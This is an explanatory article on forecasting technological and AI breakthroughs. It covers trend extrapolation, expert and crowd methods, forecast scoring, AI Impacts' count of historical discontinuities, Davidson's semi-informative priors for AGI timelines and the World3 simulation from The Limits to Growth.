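# Forecasting AI breakthroughs with models instead of expert opinion

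## What is being forecast, and what counts as a model

Technology forecasting means predicting when people will invent a machine, material, technique or process, how well it will perform and how quickly it will spread. The discipline took shape after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to identify militarily important technologies, according to the National Academies' survey *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*. People began applying it to artificial intelligence (AI) much later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, found that few people had tried to model AI progress.

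An official may have to plan for AI systems that can run a scientific research programme without human direction, though none exists yet. To forecast when they will arrive, the official can ask a specialist, convene a panel, look up what a crowd of forecasters believes, or commission a model, which is a calculation that turns stated inputs into a date or a probability. The best choice depends on what the official wants to know, and "when will the breakthrough come?" can mean several different things.

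### Three kinds of breakthrough

One kind of breakthrough is the invention of a new method. In 1986, for example, researchers discovered that a ceramic could act as a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature. Physicists had expected superconductors to be metal alloys. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the new material's threshold, around 30 degrees above absolute zero, was not far above the existing record. Someone extrapolating from past records could have predicted the temperature fairly closely without having any idea what the material would be.

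A breakthrough can also be the crossing of a useful threshold on a steady trend. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to enormous publicity, but the playing strength of chess programs had been rising fairly regularly for years. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, examined the best program's Elo rating (a number computed from game results) from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth ten years of earlier progress. The 1997 match stood out because people had chosen beating the world champion as the threshold. A different threshold gives a different date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the top machine rating passing the top human rating to 2006.

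Finally, a forecast can be about a sudden jump above the trend. Over about a thousand years, chemists improved explosives from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace measures such jumps by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to reach the same point.

Inventions and thresholds call for different forecasts. Forecasters often have no series of measurements to extend for an invention, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that fundamental conceptual breakthroughs are hard to predict by extrapolation because data on them are scarce. It adds that an invention may take years to produce a large gain in capability, because engineers still have to fit it to existing hardware and software. To forecast when a threshold will be crossed, forecasters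 need a reliable trend and an exact definition of the threshold.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't predict a sudden jump in it, but people can sometimes foresee the jump from a related trend. In 1957, the first intercontinental ballistic missile cut the time needed to carry a military payload between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile must fly extremely fast to coast across an ocean, and rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft were. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have foreseen the jump. There was much less warning of nuclear weapons, because by the time physicists understood that they were possible, a huge project to build them was already worthwhile.

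Academic terminology does not clearly distinguish these cases. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) draws three concepts of a "technological discontinuity" from earlier scholarship: an important invention, a break with the knowledge behind the previous technology, and an unusual combination of knowledge. All three concern inventions, so a chess program that surpasses the world champion through steady improvement may not qualify under any of them.

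### Capability, deployment and economic effect

A forecaster also has to specify which stage a date refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked, distinguishes three stages. The first is when some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. The third is the effect on society, which begins when productivity, employment or national security measurably changes.

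The gaps between these stages vary widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure measures use, and people can use a tool without changing how their firm works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software: language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product built on it, individuals who make simple apps with AI are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would be the later adaptation.

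A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events. An official responsible for computer security needs the computer scientist's date, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is on sale. A labour ministry has more time to watch adoption.

### From a single expert to a simulation

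The simplest method is to ask one expert. The National Academies survey records an old name for the result, the "genius forecast". An expert can answer a question even when no data exist, and may know of unpublished work. But the answer reflects one person's biases, and nobody else can retrace the expert's reasoning.

A structured panel draws on several experts while limiting the influence a forceful member could have over the others if they met in one room. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the early Cold War, participants answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organisers circulate an anonymous summary and invite everyone to revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers settle or a set number of rounds has passed, then report the median. Critics object that Delphi's pressure towards consensus can suppress valuable information held by a minority.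 Expert elicitation is the general term for structured procedures that ask experts for probabilities or ranges.

Crowd forecasts combine the estimates of many people, most of whom need not be specialists. The website Metaculus collects probabilities and scores them once the answer is known. In a prediction market, participants trade a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if the event occurs, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. These methods react quickly to news but are weaker on distant events, because traders must tie up their money for years and because the organisers' rule for settling the question may be narrower than what people care about.

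A trend model is a statistical model that projects a quantity from its own past measurements. The analyst chooses a measure and a type of curve, fits the curve to the past data, extends it, and uses the size of past deviations to put a range around the result. Moore's law, the regular growth of computer processing capability, is the standard example. The calculation doesn't include causes, so it works only while the forces behind the trend persist. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin judge that statistical models do extremely well on continuous trends with plentiful clean data and a stable underlying quantity. Most questions don't meet all of those conditions.

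Econometric models include causes, to the extent that economic data can measure them. An analyst might model productivity growth as a function of research spending, education and energy prices, and estimate the effect of each from past data. If the analyst estimates that 10% more research spending raises productivity by 1%, they can forecast productivity from a planned research budget. But they must also forecast the budget itself and assume that the relation between spending and productivity will last. A breakthrough may be a structural break, meaning a lasting change in that relation.

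A system-dynamics model is a simulation of stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. A stock is an amount that accumulates, such as a workforce; flows, such as hiring and layoffs, change it. At each small step of time the computer applies a rule of the form

new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of step

and recalculates the flows from the new stocks. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method in the 1950s, after managers at General Electric puzzled over a three-year cycle of employment in their Kentucky appliance plants. He worked through the plants' hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that the rules themselves could produce the cycle, without any help from the business cycle. The best-known descendant of that exercise is World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

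Structural AI models simulate AI progress from inputs such as computing power, money and research labour. In a basic version, the modeller first estimates how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) a given capability would require with today's methods. The modeller then projects spending on training and the price of computing to find how much compute developers can afford. The third step is to estimate algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance over time. Multiplying training compute by this gain gives effective compute. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report based its requirement on comparisons with the human brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it.

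### A difference of degree

People choose the form of each of these models, and that choice can determine the answer. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It arrived about 400 years early relative to a linear or steady exponential trend in the size of British warships. Grace found that the same warship data looked more like a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a vertical limit, and the ship was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

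Models also depend on judgement for their inputs. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes in such assumptions can shift the Biological Anchors forecast by decades. Good forecasters also consult models, and experts build them. IFP concludes that in practice people constantly blend the methods.

A forecast is model-based if it is calculated from stated inputs by stated rules, so that another person can reproduce it. A reader who rejects one input can replace it and see how far the date moves, whereas with an expert's opinion the reader can only ask the expert again. Being able to change the inputs is useful even when the central forecast is poor, and the National Academies survey ranks a model's response to different assumptions above its specific forecast.

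AI forecasting systems are a borderline case. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes them as ordinary language models inside a "scaffold", a program that leads them through a long research process. They have become very good. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026. Someone with access can rerun such a system, but nobody can write down the rules by which it weighed the evidence, so in that respect it resembles an expert more than a trend model. Skill on ordinary questions also may not carry over to the "what if" questions that planners often need answered. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on standard ones.

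### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is the point error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Even this requires a settled definition of the outcome. A forecast that computers would overtake the best human chess player in 2000 would have been three years late if judged by the 1997 Kasparov match, but six years early if judged by chess ratings, where computers took the lead in 2006.

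A single date doesn't show how confident the forecaster is, so careful forecasters give an interval. An 80% interval should contain the truth in about eight cases out of ten, and the share of intervals that do contain it is their coverage. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten different quantities and five contain the truth, for a coverage of 50%. If the ten cases are independent and each interval really has an 80% chance of containing the truth, five or fewer will do so only about 3% of the time, so overconfidence is a likelier explanation than bad luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals should have been nearly twice as wide.

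Seven successes out of ten would have been unremarkable, since a well-calibrated forecaster does that badly or worse about a third of the time. If all ten quantities depend on the same trend, one surprise can make most of the intervals miss at once, so ten cases are much weaker evidence than they seem. Coverage also doesn't measure usefulness, since an interval from next year to the year 3000 will probably contain the truth but is too wide to be useful.

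Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Checking this takes a long record of forecasts. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The newsletter *AI #196* reported in late November 2026 that the AI model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. If a joint proof counts, the 81% forecast does better on the common Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). It scores 0.04, compared with 0.49 for the 30% forecast, and lower is better. But this one result doesn't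 show that the experts who said 30% were poorly calibrated, because events with a 30% chance do happen.

Even dozens of questions may be too few to separate good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally skilled teams would show a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

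To test a model without waiting years for its forecasts to resolve, modellers use a hindcast, which is a forecast made only from data up to some past date and then scored against what happened. For example, one could fit a trend model to chess ratings up to 1990 and compare its projection for 1997 with the actual ratings. However, the modeller already knows what happened in 1997 and may unintentionally choose a curve that fits. A hindcast is more convincing when the same fixed rule is applied to many technologies and starting dates. Hindcasts also test only the kinds of event that have already happened. Human-level general AI has not arrived, so there is no arrival date to score forecasts against, and a model that predicts next year's test results well may not predict that date well.

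### Logarithmic scales

Many quantities in AI grow by multiplication, and an ordinary axis makes their early growth look flat. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line, and a jump appears as a break in that line. Chemical explosives improved from 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, which is 0.6 of an order of magnitude, while the jump from 2 to 4,500 is 3.4 orders of magnitude.

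The scale also helps turn uncertainty about a quantity into uncertainty about a date. The training compute of leading AI models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures in Sarma and colleagues' review. If two modellers disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much compute some capability requires, their dates differ by five years at fourfold growth and by slightly less than four at sixfold growth. If growth slowed to 25% a year, their dates would be 31 years apart.

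## Why breakthroughs are hard to predict: arguments and historical cases

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some forecasts are impossible in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked the belief that scholars can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. In a preface added in 1957, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that no rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, and that therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. He believed he had proved this "for strictly logical reasons" (quoted from the preface in the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*).

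According to an article in Mises Wire, the key step in Popper's argument is its second premise, that we cannot scientifically predict the growth of scientific knowledge. Popper reasoned that anyone who could state today, with good reasons, what scientists will learn only tomorrow would already know it. For example, someone who had worked out in 1985 which ceramic would superconduct at a record temperature would have made the 1986 discovery a year early. Popper applied the same reasoning to calculating machines, so a forecaster can't avoid this problem by using a model.

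The argument rules out forecasts that state the content of a discovery, but many useful forecasts don't do that. Mathematicians can't describe a proof before they find it, but they can measure how long past proofs have taken. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) reports that AI Impacts did this for notable conjectures and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. If that chance stays constant, we can expect mathematicians to settle about a quarter of today's open conjectures within 50 years, without knowing which ones.

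People can also predict the effects of a discovery without knowing its content. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) depicted atomic bombs and atomic power in industry 24 years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. Wells had no idea how such a bomb would work. This one success shows that such predictions are possible, but not that they are reliable.

Popper's argument still limits how reliably anyone can estimate the rate of future discoveries. A rate calculated from past discoveries will be wrong if a future discovery changes how people do research, and by his reasoning nobody can describe that discovery in advance. His argument matters least for predicting when a steady trend will cross a threshold. Someone extrapolating chess ratings in 1990 didn't need to know how Deep Blue's engineers would improve their program.

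### Invention as recombination

The economist W. Brian Arthur gives a more practical reason why inventions are hard to name in advance. In *The Nature of Technology* he argues that people make new technologies by combining existing ones, sometimes with a newly discovered natural effect. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Each successful combination can then become a component of later ones.

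The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Adding one more component creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. Most combinations are useless, and finding out which ones work usually means trying them. The forecaster may also be missing a component that nobody has discovered yet.

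Inventions can still arrive at a steady rate. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the patent office's codes to identify the technologies in each invention. They found that the split between new combinations of technologies and refinements of old ones stayed roughly constant, even though entirely new components had become much rarer. A forecaster could have predicted that split fairly well without being able to predict any particular invention.

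### What people said beforehand

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke to the British Association about splitting atoms. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short report in the Otago Daily Times two days later, says he dismissed hopes of getting useful energy that way as "moonshine". According to *utopia on the sidewalk* (2008), Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was irritated when he read about the speech in the foyer of a London hotel. While out walking, he realised that if some element absorbed one neutron and released two, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction.

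Rutherford was less wrong than the story suggests. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article points out that his talk was about breaking nuclei apart with accelerated protons. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, and that method does use more energy than it releases. Szilard's idea used neutrons, which have no charge and which physicists had discovered only the year before.

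Szilard knew what the missing element had to do but not which element it was. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied on beryllium, carbon and hypothetical clusters of neutrons, and the device it described would not have worked. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission, the reaction he needed, at the end of 1938. Even then Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist, called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Fermi's own team achieved one on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

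Powered flight surprised even one of its inventors. In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Existing science gave them limited guidance. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* notes that experts were still arguing about how birds soar.

In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It combined a type of network from the 1980s with graphics chips made for video games and more than a million labelled pictures. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, that drop would have taken 4.4 years, so AlexNet arrived about three and a half years early. This estimate is uncertain because the trend is based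 on only two earlier contests.

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network give more weight to some words of its input than to others. Translation systems had used attention since 2014, and the transformer kept it but dropped their word-by-word processing. This beat the best previous English-to-German translation score by about two points on a 100-point scale. Someone tracking translation scores would have seen a useful improvement but would have had little reason to expect ChatGPT five years later.

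These stories prove little about how often experts miss breakthroughs, because nobody has collected the dismissals that turned out to be correct. If experts dismiss 100 proposals and five eventually work, the experts were right 95% of the time, but a collection of famous mistakes will contain only the five.

The participants also told some of these stories years later. Szilard gave two versions of his, which leave it unclear whether the idea came to him in September or October 1933 (BBC, *A Point of View*). Yet people's expectations about AI depend heavily on their reading of such history. They will expect surprises if they think first of Szilard and delays if they think first of commercial fusion power. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes over whether human-level AI will transform society are mainly about how technology changes, and only secondarily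 about AI itself.

### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts tried to count jumps off the trend instead of relying on anecdotes. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, social media, image searches for graphs with abrupt changes, and a cash reward for good examples. It then looked for data on the more promising ones, excluding measures that nobody cares about, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

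For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving and calculated

size of jump in years = (new record − previous record) ÷ past yearly progress − years since previous record

Suppose the previous record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers compared ratios instead of differences. The measure doesn't count catching up as a jump. If a century passes with no progress and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the jump is zero.

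AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) counts 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, meaning they were worth at least 100 years. Since many trends were noisy or had few data points, a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend, and the team labelled the clear departures "robust". Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events.

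| Event | Date | Measure | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
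| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive strength by weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| Second ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Maximum superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that suddenly became relevant. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the transatlantic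 speed record reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once.

Two of the ten events followed surprises in basic physics. Nuclear weapons depended on the discovery of fission. In superconductivity, physicists took the accepted theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductors that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but the second ceramic, in 1987, worked at more than 90. Such surprises don't reliably produce jumps, though. Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances of similar importance, and few of them led immediately to a new capability.

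Sharp changes in the speed of progress often came with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. The record superconducting temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue, but Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that should be checked before anyone relies on it.

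The number of jumps also varied with the type of measure. Sixteen trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and together they contained only two jumps, neither large. One possible explanation is that people can push a single feature very far if they are willing to sacrifice others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but they carried little explosive and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

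Famous inventions often produced no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before it was widely used. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. This faster growth changed the world over several generations, but the investigation found no robust jump in the number of books.

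### How far the sample can be trusted

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats that figure as a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies that have such jumps, because its team looked for jumps, took suggestions from people who had noticed one, and kept the cases that seemed promising.

The ten events are also not all independent. Four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where ships had been the fastest option for centuries, so anything faster would stand out. The number of jumps depends partly on how many measures the researchers chose for each event, on the choice of curve, as the *Great Eastern* shows, and on personal judgement about which jumps were robust. Grace expects further checking to add or remove no more than three events.

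On average, the trends had a large, robust jump about once per thousand years of data. Taken at face value, that rate gives a similar trend a 3% chance of such a jump in the next 30 years. This is too high for an ordinary trend because of how the team chose its cases. But the average could also be too low for a modern trend, because some of the trends go back thousands of years, with very sparse early records, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in these trends. Some statistical models represent this pattern by treating performance as a series of sudden steps separated by long waits.

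The investigation offers very little evidence about AI. Only two of its trends, chess ratings and image recognition, involved AI, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. Both datasets end before the recent leaps in AI test scores.

### Base rates for something that has never happened

A count of past jumps can't be used to predict when a particular invention will arrive. A base-rate model is meant to estimate this from the number of attempts so far and their outcomes. But before something is invented, every attempt at it has failed, so simply dividing successes by attempts would give a probability of zero.

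The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance p of success, and before the first attempt every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After N failures, large values of p look less plausible, because the probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Averaging p over the values that remain plausible gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

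∫p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession for a record of failures only. It gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then dividing successes by attempts. The chance that the next M attempts also fail is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1).

Davidson applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He starts the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and treats each year as one attempt. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 was 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

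Davidson considers this figure too high. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. It hardly changes the forecast for 2036, because after 768 failed months the chance of success in the next 192 is still 20%. The start date makes a large difference to that forecast. Starting in 1800 lowers it to 7%, and starting in 2000 raises it to 43%.

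Davidson corrects the optimism by replacing the 50% with a much lower chance of success on the first attempt. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior" because it includes some general knowledge about how hard inventions are but nothing about how close AI researchers have come. If the first attempt has a chance of 1/K, then after N failures the next one has a chance of 1/(K + N). With Davidson's central choice of 1/300, the annual chance falls only to 1/364 after 64 failed years, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

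Davidson bases his choice of 1/300 on comparisons with other inventions and discoveries. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and tries to allow for the failures missing from such a list. He also considers how often technology has transformed work and society, how many transformative technologies could plausibly arrive in one decade, and the record of mathematical conjectures. He describes all these arguments as fairly weak and accepts any value from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

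Instead of a year, an attempt could be each 1% increase in the total research ever done, if progress depends on research effort, or in the largest amount of training compute, if it depends on computing power. Both were growing quickly when Davidson wrote, so these definitions give more attempts per year and higher probabilities.

| Unit of attempt | First-year chance 1/1,000 | First-year chance 1/300 | First-year chance 1/100 | High first-year chance, count starts in 2000 |
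|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table gives Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036. The central figure for compute is higher partly because he gives half the weight in that version to a late start date. He combines the versions, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Although this forecast comes from a model, its most important inputs are matters of judgement.

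The start date matters much less when the assumed chance of success in the first year is low. If that chance is 1/1,000, counting calendar years from either 1956 or 2000 gives 1.5%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate work, would give 0.2%, but only if a Bronze Age year counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weights early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the time before 1956 adds up to only 139 to 220 modern years.

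A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that AI research had no clear "first trial", so assigning it a probability is meaningless. Davidson replies that the trials are a convenient fiction, and that the formula really describes a spread of beliefs about the total effort AGI will take. A reader can judge whether that spread is reasonable without believing in separate trials. He also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. That version's yearly probabilities of AGI started much lower, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

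The more serious limitation is that the model does not take signs of progress as an input. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the probability of AGI by 2036 in the calendar-year version with a first-year chance of 1/300 will fall from 4.2% to 2.6%, because six more years will have counted as failed attempts and only ten will remain. The drop would be the same whether AI had stagnated since 2020 or improved enormously. Davidson intended the result as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving.

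## Simulating the world economy: The Limits to Growth

Davidson's formula has only a few inputs, and none describes the economy in which people would make the invention. Simulations of the world economy link population, factories, farmland, mines and pollution, and calculate how each changes the others year by year. *The Limits to Growth* used one of these simulations, World3, to conclude in 1972 that growth would stop within a century. Economists objected that the model left out continuing technical progress. The dispute shows how much the results of a large simulation can depend on an assumed rate of invention.

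### From World2 to World3

World3 grew out of World2, a smaller model built by Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. He built it after addressing a June 1970 meeting in Bern of the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with the world's long-term problems, and published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that government programmes are often ineffective or harmful because social systems respond in ways that people don't expect.

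World2 had five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital used in farming, natural resources and pollution. Forrester calculated each flow by multiplying several effects together. For example:

births per year = population × normal birth rate × effect of living standards × effect of food × effect of crowding × effect of pollution

Each effect equals 1 under 1970 conditions. As conditions change, it rises or falls along a curve that the modeller draws.

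Dennis Meadows, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 17 that expanded this into World3, a model with about 150 equations. He, Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented the results in *The Limits to Growth*. *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) describes how World3 divides people into four age groups and capital into industrial capital, such as factories, and service capital, such as schools and hospitals. The model also tracks farmland, soil fertility, one combined stock of non-renewable resources and one of long-lived pollution.

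Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital produces more output, some of which people invest in more capital. Five other loops hold growth back: deaths, the wearing out of capital, soil erosion, damage from pollution and resource depletion.

Delays can make these restraints act too late. In World3, families take a generation or two to become smaller after incomes rise. Pollution can also do its damage long after people release it. If the damage takes 20 years to appear and emissions grow by 4% a year, annual emissions will have more than doubled by the time people feel the effect of one year's emissions.

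The team had to draw many of the model's curves with little evidence. *The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that global data on how pollution affects life expectancy were meagre. The team assumed that ten times the pollution of the early 1970s would hardly shorten lives, but that a hundred times as much would shorten them greatly. It tried several curves and settled for a guess, because the choice made little difference to the overall pattern of growth and decline.

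### How growth ends in the standard run

The main scenario in the 1972 book, the "standard run", assumes no great change in people's values or in how the world economy had worked for the previous century. It starts in 1900 and roughly follows the historical record to 1970. By then, population has risen from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, and about 95% of the original resources remain, enough to last another 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

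Industry keeps growing, and as resources run down, it needs more and more capital to extract what is left. A simplified calculation shows why this becomes a crisis. Suppose three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, and 7% of all capital wears out each year. A world with 300 units of capital must replace 21 units a year. If mines and wells use 5% of the capital, the rest produces 95 units of output, and replacement takes 22% of it. If they use half, output falls to 50 units and replacement takes 42%. If they use 70%, output falls to 30 units and replacement takes 70%, which leaves only 9 units for food, health care and everything else.

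In the standard run, capital eventually wears out faster than investment replaces it, so industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals decline too, because they depend on industry for fertiliser, equipment and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, partly because many people are young and have not had children yet. Then shortages of food and health care raise the death rate, and population falls. The modellers call this pattern "overshoot and collapse".

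The team's 1974 technical report gives dates for its version of this run. Industrial output and food per person peak in 2015, and population peaks at 7 billion in 2030. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, deliberately left the vertical scales off its graphs and states that the exact timing of events is not meaningful. The team wanted to find out whether the world would tend towards steady growth, oscillation or collapse, and argued that this "behaviour mode" depends much more on the feedback loops than on the exact numbers. They still predicted that growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest" if the present system did not change in any major way.

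### Technology as an assumption

World3 has no equation for invention. *The Limits to Growth* explains that the modelers could not represent technology as a single quantity, because birth control pills, high-yield grains and offshore oil rigs affect different parts of the world system. To study a technology, they changed the relevant numbers by hand, often in a single step in 1975.

| Assumption | What ends growth |
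|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling cuts the use of new resources per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and pollution per unit of output also falls to a quarter | Shortage of food |

*The Limits to Growth* describes some of these assumptions as more optimistic than realistic. Even so, each improvement let the simulated economy grow until it met a different limit. The economy avoided collapse only in runs where people also chose to stop the growth of population and industrial capital.

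In later versions of World3, technology improves more gradually. In the technology scenarios of the 2004 edition, resource use per unit of output can fall by up to 4% a year, and pollution and crop yields can improve at similar rates. But the modellers still chose the maximum rates, the delays and the costs.

### How much the assumed rate matters

A single resource is enough to show why these choices are so important. Suppose the world has enough of it to last S years at today's rate of use, and that use grows at a rate g, compounded continuously. After T years, people will have used

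(e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

years' worth at today's rate. Setting this equal to S gives the time until the resource runs out:

T = ln(1 + gS) ÷ g

If S is 250 years and use grows by 4% a year, the resource lasts ln(1 + 0.04 × 250) ÷ 0.04, or about 60 years. If output grows by 4% a year but each unit of output needs 2% less of the resource every year, total use grows by only 2% a year, and the resource lasts about 90 years.

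| Assumption, with output growing 4% a year | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| No technical progress | 60 |
| Twice as much of the resource | 76 |
| Twice as much, and use per unit of output falls to a quarter at once | 110 |
| Use per unit of output falls 2% a year | 90 |
| Use per unit of output falls 3% a year | 125 |
| Use per unit of output falls 4% a year | 250 |
| Use per unit of output falls 5% a year | Never |

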